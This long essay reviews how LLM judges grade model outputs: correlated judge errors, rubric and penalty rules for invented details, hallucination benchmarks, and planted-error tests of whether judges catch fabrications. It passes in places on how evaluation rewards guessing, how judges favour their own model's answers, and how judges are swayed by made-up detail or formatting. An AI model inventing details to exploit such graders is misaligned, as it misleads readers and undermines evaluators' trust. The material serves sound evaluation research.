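Different kinds of judges can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. On the 84 errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident on criteria with graded levels, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. Independent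 errors would have produced about 50%. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Combining the judges' votes was never significantly better than using the most accurate judge alone.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the two kinds of judge also tend to change their verdicts on the same cases. When one judge changed its verdict in a robustness test, a judge of the other kind did too 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same.

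Shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate by how much:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When the study's ten small judges chose between two responses, their errors had a correlation of 0.206, so they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, although they come from different companies.

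Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, three excellent judges will all be marked wrong on nearly the same 3% of items. For a judge that is right 92% of the time, that is more than a third of its errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their estimate, but they report this for the ten small judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Rao and Callison-Burch's results have a similar problem. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

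Judges probably share fewer errors when the criteria are clear. Peng and colleagues dropped ambiguous criteria from their study and found that three strong judges mostly made different mistakes. Most of the evidence that judges share many errors comes from quality ratings or choices between responses, not from checklists of explicit constraints. A second judge from another company may therefore be more useful for checking whether a notice gives the Sunday hours than whether it sounds friendly.

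### Why exam answers may be easier

In one setting, cheap judges did as well as expensive ones. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, then graded all the answers three times at the same three levels. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Six configurations of larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores.

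To see why, Lin removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges are interchangeable and 0 when scores depend entirely on who is grading. Agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had only the official answer, without the criteria and point levels. When they had neither, agreement fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7% of full marks, and reasoning effort began to matter. Agreement evidently depended mostly on the official answer, though three of the 12 questions didn't have one. The mathematics question was still easy to grade without its answer, presumably because the judges could solve it themselves.

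When a question has an official answer, the examiners have already decided what counts as correct, and the judge mostly has to compare the response with that answer. Most multi-constraint requests have no official answer. Thousands of different notices could satisfy the library's request, and there is no answer key for what sounds friendly. The essay questions in Lin's study are closer to this situation. On those questions, the judges gave all six writers almost the same score, whatever the rubric contained. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

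The study also can't show that the judges were right, because no human examiner marked the answers. The judges gave every blank sheet zero and the official answers 99% on average, but those are easy cases. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows a risk of relying on a rubric. Three Claude models of different sizes agreed on at least 97% of checklist decisions, and when repeated revision had made one rubric much worse, the results collapsed in the same way under all three.

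Answer keys can also lead judges to make the same errors when a good answer doesn't match the key. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers, and they shared about two-thirds of their errors.

In MCJudgeBench, constraints that require a response to stay within a supplied text were among the least stable for several judges, even though the judge can check the response against the text, which should make them easier to grade. One likely reason is that a judge has to search the whole notice to confirm that Ms Harlow never said something, whereas an exam's answer key gives the answer in a line or two.

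## Scoring rules for invented details

A grader that finds an invented detail needs a rule for how much to lower the score. Suppose a parish council asks a model to turn an engineer's survey of a closed footbridge into an item for the village newsletter. The item must be under 300 words, use plain language, and cover why the bridge closed and when it will reopen.

One model writes a long item that makes 20 claims. The survey supports 18 of them, but the model made up the other two: that the repairs will cost £40,000, and that a diver inspected the foundations. A second model writes a short item with five claims, all of which the survey supports. Both items meet all four constraints. These are their scores under eight rules, if the grader notices both inventions, which is far from certain:

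| Rule | Long item | Short item |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of the four constraints | 100% | 100% |
| The same checklist plus one faithfulness item | 80% | 100% |
| Share of claims supported | 90% | 100% |
| Share supported, reduced for items with fewer than ten claims | 90% | 37% |
| Must address the request, then must be fully supported | Fail | Pass |
| Ten points for the constraints, minus four for inventing anything | 60% | 100% |
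| One point per sound claim, minus one per invention | 16 | 5 |
| One point per sound claim, minus nine per invention | 0 | 5 |

The long item wins under two of these rules and the short one under five, although nobody disputes which claims are invented.

### One more line on the checklist

A plain checklist has no place to record the £40,000, just as the one for Ida's letter had none for the invented 7 pm start. This gap also affects training, because Wen and colleagues use the share of listed constraints that IF-CRITIC passes as the reward for other models. Telling a judge to consider only the listed constraints helps stop it from adding requirements of its own, as judges tend to do, but a judge that follows this instruction will also ignore the diver.

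The obvious fix is to add a fifth question that asks, "Does the survey support every statement in the item?" The long item fails this question, so its score drops to 80%. The size of the drop depends on the number of questions in the checklist. On a 20-question checklist, the same failure would lower the score by five points instead of 20, and under all-or-nothing scoring it would reduce the score to zero.

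In each case, the number of invented details doesn't affect the score. An item with ten made-up claims also scores 80%, so a model that has already invented the cost loses nothing more by inventing the diver. Softening the question can make the problem worse. If the judge scores the item by the share of supported claims and then counts anything above one half as a pass, as Purpura and colleagues do with their partial scores, the long item passes easily.

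The fifth question could instead be whether every statement is true. A model would then not be penalized for correctly naming the river when the name isn't in the survey. But the judge would have to find out whether a diver really went down, and it is unlikely to learn that about a village footbridge from the web or from memory.

### Counting claims

Claim-level scoring makes the number of inventions count. A program or model splits the response into short claims, a grader checks each one, and the score is the share that pass:

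supported share = supported claims / all claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this approach popular with *FActScore*. They asked models to write biographies, split the text into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information, and checked these against Wikipedia. A model's score is the percentage of facts Wikipedia supports in each biography, averaged over all its biographies. ChatGPT scored 58%. Paying people to check every fact is expensive, so they also built an automated version, which estimated the scores with an error of less than 2%. That error applies to a model's overall score, which can be accurate even if the checker misjudges many individual facts, as long as its false passes and false fails roughly cancel out.

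Splitting a sentence into claims involves some judgment. "Contractors will replace the decking in April at a cost of £40,000" could count as one unsupported claim, or as two supported claims and one unsupported. The finer split gives the model a better score for the same sentence. A model can also raise its score without removing any invented details, by adding statements that nobody could object to. If the long item added 20 of these, such as that the bridge crosses the river, its supported share would rise from 90% to 95%.

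A grader can check claims against a supplied source, web search results or what the judge model learned in training. Using a supplied source is simplest and gives a faithfulness score. When there is no source, the grader can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires models to cite sources for their factual assertions in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and its judge then searches repeatedly for evidence, with the citations as a starting point. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a model checked claims with Google searches and agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the model correct in 76. Relying on the judge's training needs no source or search, but it is risky because the judge can share the writer's misconceptions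 and lacks information about most obscure subjects.

The supported share rewards saying little, whatever evidence the claims are checked against. The short item scores 100% and the long one 90%, and an item consisting only of "The bridge is closed" would score 100% too. FActScore also leaves out cases in which the model declines to answer, so refusing all the difficult ones can only help the model's score. This may not matter much in a test of biographies, since people who want a biography expect several paragraphs, but it matters a lot in a test of newsletter items with a maximum length and no minimum.

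One common repair, used in the code released with FActScore, multiplies the score of any response with fewer than ten claims by e^(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of claims. For the short item this factor is 0.37. Another common repair, from Wei and colleagues, sets a number K of supported claims that a reader would want. It calculates recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and combines recall with the supported share in an F1 score. If the villagers want 20 facts, the long item scores 0.90 and the short one 0.40. If they want five, the scores are 0.95 and 1.00. The right K depends on how much detail the reader wants, which the council never specified.

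Neither repair checks whether the claims answer the request. A response could reach any K with true but irrelevant statements about the history of bridges, so claim-level scoring still needs a checklist.

### Gates

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Google, uses 1,719 examples, each with a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three judge models first decide whether the response addresses the request, and evasive responses are disqualified. The judges then decide whether the document fully supports the response. The final score is an average over the judges.

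The first step disqualifies responses that don't address the request, so a model can't win with "The bridge is closed" if the judges enforce it. Disqualification lowered models' scores by between 1 and 5 percentage points, so most responses did address the request. But this step only sets a minimum. The short item's five sound claims then count as much as 20 would, and the long item fails for its two invented details, just as it would for ten.

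Jacovi and colleagues tested several versions of the judges' prompts against human ratings on a held-out set and kept those that agreed best. This selection tends to make the measured agreement slightly too high. They also found that the judges scored responses from their own model about three percentage points higher on average, so they use three judges from different companies. Averaging the three scores reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, and a model whose developer has no judge on the panel gets no such boost.

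A gate can also work in the other direction. According to the catalogue of tests on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Graders may disagree about which hallucinations are material. The made-up £40,000 would surely count, since villagers might object to the expense, but the diver is less clear. The rule suits legal work better than a newsletter, because a single false citation can ruin a legal document.

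### Negative points

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lets inventions cost something without costing everything. Physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the response meets each criterion. "Meeting" a negative criterion means doing something bad, such as giving a dangerous dose. The score for one conversation is:

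score = points earned, including negative points / total positive points available

Suppose the newsletter's four constraints are worth ten points together and inventing anything loses four. The long item then scores 60%. But a rubric of this kind can also reward useful detail. If describing the diversion, which only the long item does, is worth five more points, the long item scores 11 out of 15, or 73%, and the short one scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. The rubric's author has in effect decided that directions for walkers do slightly more good than an invented cost does harm.

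I think this is the most sensible arrangement for open-ended requests, because people can at least see the weights and argue about them. It still shares the weakness of the single checklist item, since one criterion against inventions deducts four points whether the model invents one detail or ten. Separate criteria for different inventions would fix this, but the rubric's author would have to guess what models will make up. Few people writing a rubric for a footbridge, for example, would anticipate an invented diver.

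Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians on criteria that apply to many conversations. Its macro-F1 was only 0.709, but the physicians didn't agree with one another very well either, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes. The comparison covers many kinds of behaviour, including whether a response refers an emergency to a doctor and whether it asks for missing information, so a good average doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 catches an invented dose.

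### When a guess is worth making

The rules so far set the penalty for an invented detail by intuition. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive the penalty from how confident a model should be before it answers. They first proposed this rule in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

The proposal starts from the incentive to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model that is 10% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.1 for guessing and zero for saying "I don't know". Guessing is better at any confidence above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks surveyed in the preprint grade this way, including IFEval. The tenth, WildBench, scores from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

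Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, while abstaining costs nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so the whole expression is positive only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain when it doesn't. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for 0.75 it is 3, and for 0.9 it is 9. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that is a slip, since 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

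An equivalent reward version has no negative points. A correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so the model compares p with t directly. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0, the scores under the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their experiments because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, it makes sense to guess only when more than 75% sure.

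They designed the rule for questions with one answer, but it can also apply to each claim in a newsletter item, with silence counting as abstention:

| Threshold | Cost of an invention | Long item | Short item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The two items tie when the penalty for an invention is 6.5 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 87%. That matches the share of the long item's extra claims that are sound: if the short item's five claims all appear in the long one, the long item adds 15 more, of which 13 are sound. Extra claims raise the score if the share that is sound exceeds the threshold. Scoring by the share of supported claims alone would rank the short item higher even if 99% of the extra claims were sound.

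Whether the rule applies to each claim or to the whole response makes a big difference. A model that is 98% sure of each of 20 independent claims has only a 67% chance of getting all of them right. With a threshold of 75%, it should make all 20 claims if they are scored separately, but write nothing if the response is scored as a single answer. Evaluators don't always specify which they mean. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) told models that a wrong answer would lose them nine points. Some of its problems require several quantities, and the prompt left unclear whether these would be scored together or separately.

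Kalai and colleagues' more original suggestion is an "open rubric", which tells the model the penalty for a false statement. The harm from a false statement depends on the situation. Inventing the capacity of a lift, for example, is more serious than inventing what an acronym stands for. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score better at some penalties and a bold one at others, so developers can fairly object to the grader's choice. Stating the penalty in the prompt means that one model can in principle do best at all of them, by guessing when the penalty is low, as in an exam, and declining to answer when it is high, as in a hospital.

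Some evaluators don't tell the assistants about the penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests assistants that answer from a company's documents and deducts four points per error, so answering improves the expected score only when an assistant is more than 80% confident. The assistants receive only the questions, so that the test measures how often the products abstain as sold. That is the right choice for a buyer who can't change the product's instructions.

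An open rubric only works if models act on it, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

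Moon ran similar tests on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. This increase is weak evidence of caution, because with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, the higher threshold also made the models abstain less. One version gave inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

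Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. These models have between three and eight billion parameters, and larger ones evidently respond more. Still, a high abstention rate under a stated penalty doesn't prove that a model is using the penalty to decide, because it may be abstaining only because the prompt allows it.

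### AA-Omniscience

The best-known benchmark with a penalty for errors is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt says that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts each answer into one of four classes: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The developers chose it because it matched manual grading better than three other models. The two main measures are:

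- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Each error subtracts one point, so a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. That threshold is low for medicine or law. Partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8, count the same as abstaining.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Suppose the villagers had 20 questions about the bridge, and each claim in the newsletter answers one. The long item gets 18 right and two wrong, so its net score is 80, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it left no question unanswered. The short item's net score is 25 and its hallucination rate is 0%.

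In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A program that abstained on everything would have come fourth. Scores have since risen enormously. At the start of November 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis listed these leaders on version 1.1:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
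| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored two points lower on it on average.

Claude Fable 5.1 was also the most accurate model, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon must have answered fewer than half correctly, because otherwise its very low hallucination rate would have put it in the top three on net score.

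The choice of penalty therefore strongly affects the top of the ranking. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by nine points. The two are level at a penalty of about half a point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of about a third. At a penalty of nine points, Carbon scores about 18 and Fable about −130. Fable might well abstain more if the prompt stated such a high penalty, but the standard prompt doesn't state one, so these results can't show whether it would.

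Artificial Analysis no longer uses the net score in its overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5%. A model that declined every question would earn zero under the net score, but it would now get full marks on the second component, which is a third of the credit available from the two.

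Artificial Analysis (2026) has also begun to grade confidence directly. In its Decision Index, updated in November, each right answer scores between 50 and 100 and each wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence. A confident error therefore scores lower than a hesitant one. This method requires a numerical probability for each answer, which a newsletter item doesn't have, although "the repairs may cost around £40,000" does express some doubt.

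### Broken constraints as hallucinations

All these rules distinguish invented details from broken constraints, but some researchers call both hallucinations. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) counts a wrong format or an ignored length limit as an "instruction hallucination". *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses "intent hallucination" for a response that leaves out part of the request or answers a request the user didn't make.

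Hao and colleagues give an example of an omission in which a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed round the world, and GPT-4o includes Ferdinand Magellan, who was Portuguese. They call the answer factually accurate but hallucinated. It isn't a very good example, because Magellan was killed in the Philippines before the voyage ended. In their example of a misinterpretation, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model summarises an article anyway.

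Their Constraint Score measures this with a weighted checklist. The score is ten times the weight of the constraints met, divided by the total weight, so it misses invented details, as the first row in the table does. The long newsletter item, with its invented £40,000 and diver, would score 10 and count as free of hallucination. An entirely accurate item that left out the reopening date would count as hallucinated.

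On 1,000 responses, the Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50 against human scores, compared with 4.72 for a judge that gave each response a single mark from 1 to 10. But the annotators had instructions to score constraint by constraint, as the metric does, so the comparison mostly shows that the model can apply this procedure much as people do. It can't show that people would call the failures hallucinations or weigh them the same way.

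The case for merging the two ideas is that fact-checking alone misses many bad answers. Hao and colleagues checked the facts in flawed answers to questions that asked for a list of things meeting several conditions. Depending on the topic and difficulty, 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's flawed answers and 84% to 98% of Llama 3 8B's were factually accurate but didn't meet the conditions. A developer who looked only at factual errors would think Llama 3 8B was doing much better than it was.

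Hao and colleagues report that, in every category, GPT-4o's flawed answers were less often factually accurate than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A fact-checker would therefore catch a larger share of GPT-4o's failures, which is evidence against their conclusion that fact-checking becomes less effective as models get larger.

Merging also avoids some awkward borderline cases. A model that summarises an article that doesn't exist has both misread the request and invented the content, so it would be odd to choose only one description.

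This hides what went wrong. Fixing a missing reopening date requires closer attention to the request, while fixing a made-up cost requires a check against the survey. The errors also do different damage, because a villager can see that the date is missing and ask for it, but can't tell that the £40,000 is false.

A merged score can also make serious inventions look minor. In one of Hao and colleagues' tests, models had to summarise and compare three articles, one of which the researchers had removed. The right response was to notice that an article was missing and stop. GPT-4o handled only 6% of these cases perfectly, yet its average score was 7.60 out of 10, which counts as partial satisfaction on the researchers' scale. Most of the request concerned the two articles provided, so a model could earn most of the points however it handled the third.

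## Experiments that plant errors and watch the judge

The scoring rules for invented details only work if the judge detects those details. To measure how often it does, researchers plant an error by changing one fact in a good response, then have the judge grade both versions. For example, they might take an accurate newsletter item and change the month a footbridge will reopen from May to June. The two versions are otherwise identical, so only the error or random variation can make their scores differ. Nobody has to label the versions, because the researchers already know which one is wrong.

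Researchers can measure how far the score falls, check whether the judge's written feedback mentions the error, or show the judge both versions and see which it picks. These measures can give very different results for the same judge. The experiment also needs some error-free responses, because a judge that marks every response as flawed would catch every planted error.

### Two experiments from 2024

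Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, started with a small chat model's answers to a popular benchmark, in which a judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The researchers changed one salient fact in each answer by hand, for example by turning a condition that always holds into one that never does. For other versions, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the style of the answers, with instructions not to change or remove any facts. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge. The model's score fell by these percentages:

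| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland wording | 8% |
| One false fact | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is a bit lopsided because the sarcastic versions were meant to be obnoxious and irritating throughout, while the false fact affected only one statement. An answer with one mistake may also be better than the answer it competes with, so even a judge that detected every mistake might not have lowered the score much more. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the judge missed the errors or detected them but gave them little weight.

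Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, avoided this problem by reading the judges' feedback. An annotator planted false information in 88 highly rated Korean responses, and the researchers kept the 54 in which all three reviewers recognised the error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, then graded each response individually. Each identified only nine of the 54 errors. Of the 34 errors that changed only a word or so, GPT-4o found one and Claude found none. Of the seven that altered a whole paragraph, GPT-4o found four and Claude found six.

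The judges did better when they saw the sound and corrupted versions side by side. Claude picked the sound version in 68.5% of pairs and GPT-4o in 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude named the real error in its feedback on 32 pairs and made up a reason for its choice in another 16. For GPT-4o, the counts were 26 and 13.

The judges may have preferred the corrupted version when they didn't spot the error. If GPT-4o always chose correctly when it named the real error, it chose correctly in only 10 of the other 28 pairs. On the same assumption, Claude chose correctly in only 5 of the other 22. Two reward models picked the uncorrupted version in 43% and 39% of all pairs. The samples are small, and most of the questions were about Korean culture, which the models may not have known well.

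### Newer tests

Judges now seem to catch most planted errors, but the new tests differ too much from the old ones to show exactly how much judges have improved. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 2,092 pairs of short explanations, mostly for exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and science. One explanation in each pair was sound, and the other had one of four flaws: a made-up fact, reversed logic, an excessive claim or a missing qualification. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures. But GPT-4o was one of the seven, and its feedback had missed five in six of the errors in the Korean responses, so much of the apparent progress since 2024 must come from easier conditions.

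A harder set of 139 pairs separated the judges more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote both answers in each pair to make the flaw harder to see, without reference to which pairs the judges had got wrong. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Judge | All flaws | Made-up fact | Missing qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 | 71.8 | 38.3 |
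| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 76.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 26.9 | 51.7 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with the made-up fact nearly three times out of four. That is far worse than guessing, so the made-up facts must have made it more likely to choose those answers. A preference for fuller answers would explain this, and also why GPT-4o-mini was one of the better judges of missing qualifications, where the fuller answer is the right one. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4o did badly on both. The last two columns cover only 39 and 30 pairs, so small differences in them mean little.

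Li and colleagues also changed how the answers were presented, using another hard set of 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in both the plain and the more polished versions of 73.9% of pairs. When the researchers instead padded the flawed answer to about twice its length, Llama chose correctly in both the plain and the padded versions of only 32.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% in both tests.

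### Planting the error in the source

An edit to a finished response can leave traces, such as a false figure that clashes with the next sentence. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided this by planting the error in the source. They took questions with supporting passages and had a model rewrite every passage that supported one key claim. In one example, a 48% rise in a basketball league's attendance became 35% in the rewritten passages. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged all the answers against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

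The judges caught about 83% of the errors that the answers had picked up. They caught 85% when an answer repeated only the false claim, but 67% when it gave both the true and the false versions. Much of the improvement over the 17% in the Korean study must come from giving the judges the passages, which let them check the claim without knowing anything about basketball. Judges were also no more lenient towards their own model's errors. Their catch rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than that of the other two judges on the same answers, which could easily be chance.

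The judges also flagged many answers that hadn't repeated the planted claim. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 contained some other real error, two had the wrong label, and one was unclear. One answer attributed an accounting rule to America's securities regulator, but the passages attributed it to the body that sets accounting standards. The label recorded only whether the planted error was present, so the judge was marked wrong for finding a different one.

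This is good evidence that counting every unexpected flag as a mistake makes judges look worse than they are. It is weaker evidence that judges rarely raise false alarms, because only one person reviewed the cases and there were only 25. Even if those 25 had been a random sample, the true share of false alarms among unexpected flags could be as high as 12%.

The design also affects the result. Most of the apparent false alarms involved responses that declined to answer or reported conflicting evidence, and the rewriting may have created some of those conflicts. If so, the response accurately described the passages its writer saw but not the ones the judge saw. The reviewer counted such cases as real errors, though Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that some would be artefacts of the experiment under a less strict reading.

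### Why made-up detail can raise a score

A judge that can't check a claim has to go by how the response reads. Exact figures and names usually come from people who know their subject, so they make a response look well informed. An invented detail has the same effect if the judge doesn't recognise it as false. *BiasScope* (2026) calls the preference for detail that adds no relevance or accuracy "elaboration bias".

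Suppose an unnoticed invention raises the score by b points and one that the judge catches lowers it by c. If the judge catches a share d of inventions, the average effect of adding one is:

(1 − d) × b − d × c

At the Korean study's catch rate of 9 in 54, inventing details raises the average score unless the penalty c is at least five times b. At a catch rate of 83%, a penalty of about a fifth of b is enough. The less often a judge catches invented details, the larger the penalty has to be for those it does catch.

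Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured how strongly specific detail and a confident tone affect judges. They started with pairs of responses in which people had preferred one. A model rewrote the worse response to add specific details and removed such details from the better one, while trying to keep their relative quality the same. The researchers did the same for confident tone, attractive formatting and several other features. The table gives the percentage of each judge's originally correct choices that became wrong:

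| Judge | Specific detail | Confident tone | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 5.9 | 22.1 |
| o4-mini | 5.6 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5 | 35.3 | 41.1 |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.6 | 68.4 | 53.2 |
| Auto-J 13B | 75.1 | 45.5 | 61.9 |

Specific detail often misled GPT-3.5 and the last two judges, which are older models trained specifically for grading. It rarely misled the four general-purpose models from 2025, which were more susceptible to a confident tone and even more susceptible to formatting.

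The low figures may be somewhat too low. Adding detail can improve a response, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and dropped those where it no longer agreed with the human preference. This left 362 of 500 pairs for specific detail, but it also removed any pairs in which the detail had fooled Gemini, which are probably the ones most likely to fool other strong judges. However, not every changed verdict is evidence of bias. Across all the features tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times.

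*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty, which can count against honest responses. For example, "the repairs may cost around £40,000" could score lower than the same invented figure stated flatly. A plausible explanation can also help a false claim succeed. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges assessed answers to questions about images. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did, although the image, question and answer stayed the same.

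*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a finding that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as models, so human labels on unchecked responses may contain the same bias.

### Does detail signal quality?

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether detailed responses are usually better, which would justify judges in rewarding detail. In the study, 21 judges compared about 50,000 pairs of responses from 17 datasets, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. The preferred responses tended to be the more verbose ones in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but the less verbose ones in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark criteria. Verbosity isn't quite the same as specific detail, but the reversal shows that rewarding fuller responses can help on one kind of task and hurt on another.

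Judges also agree more often on how detailed a response is than on whether it is true. For one pair of home workout plans, all 19 judges in the main analysis found the same plan more specific, but they split 11 to 8 on which was better overall. Across all 21 judges, pairs of judges that preferred different responses still agreed on 83.6% of the separate qualities. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

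Oddly, the two judges agreed 89.2% of the time on which response contained more hallucinations. The analysis counts only comparisons where both gave a definite answer that didn't change with the order of the responses, so this figure may come mostly from obvious cases.

So the reply is partly right, but it is weakest for invented details. When a surveyor writes that repairs will cost £40,000, the figure suggests that someone has worked out the cost. A language model can produce the same figure without working anything out. Among ordinary responses, the more detailed ones may still be better on average, but that doesn't justify crediting a particular detail that nobody has checked.

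### When reference material has gaps

Giving the judge a reference to check against clearly helped in the Eval-Pair Matrix experiment, but it can backfire if the reference is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, the numbered documents that define how networks communicate. Newer documents often replace older ones, and the publisher records exactly which documents replace which.

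The judge checked answers that cited one of these documents. In the faulty answers, the cited document had already been replaced by the date in question. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents, but not the sentences announcing the replacement. When also given a line from the correct record, four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults.

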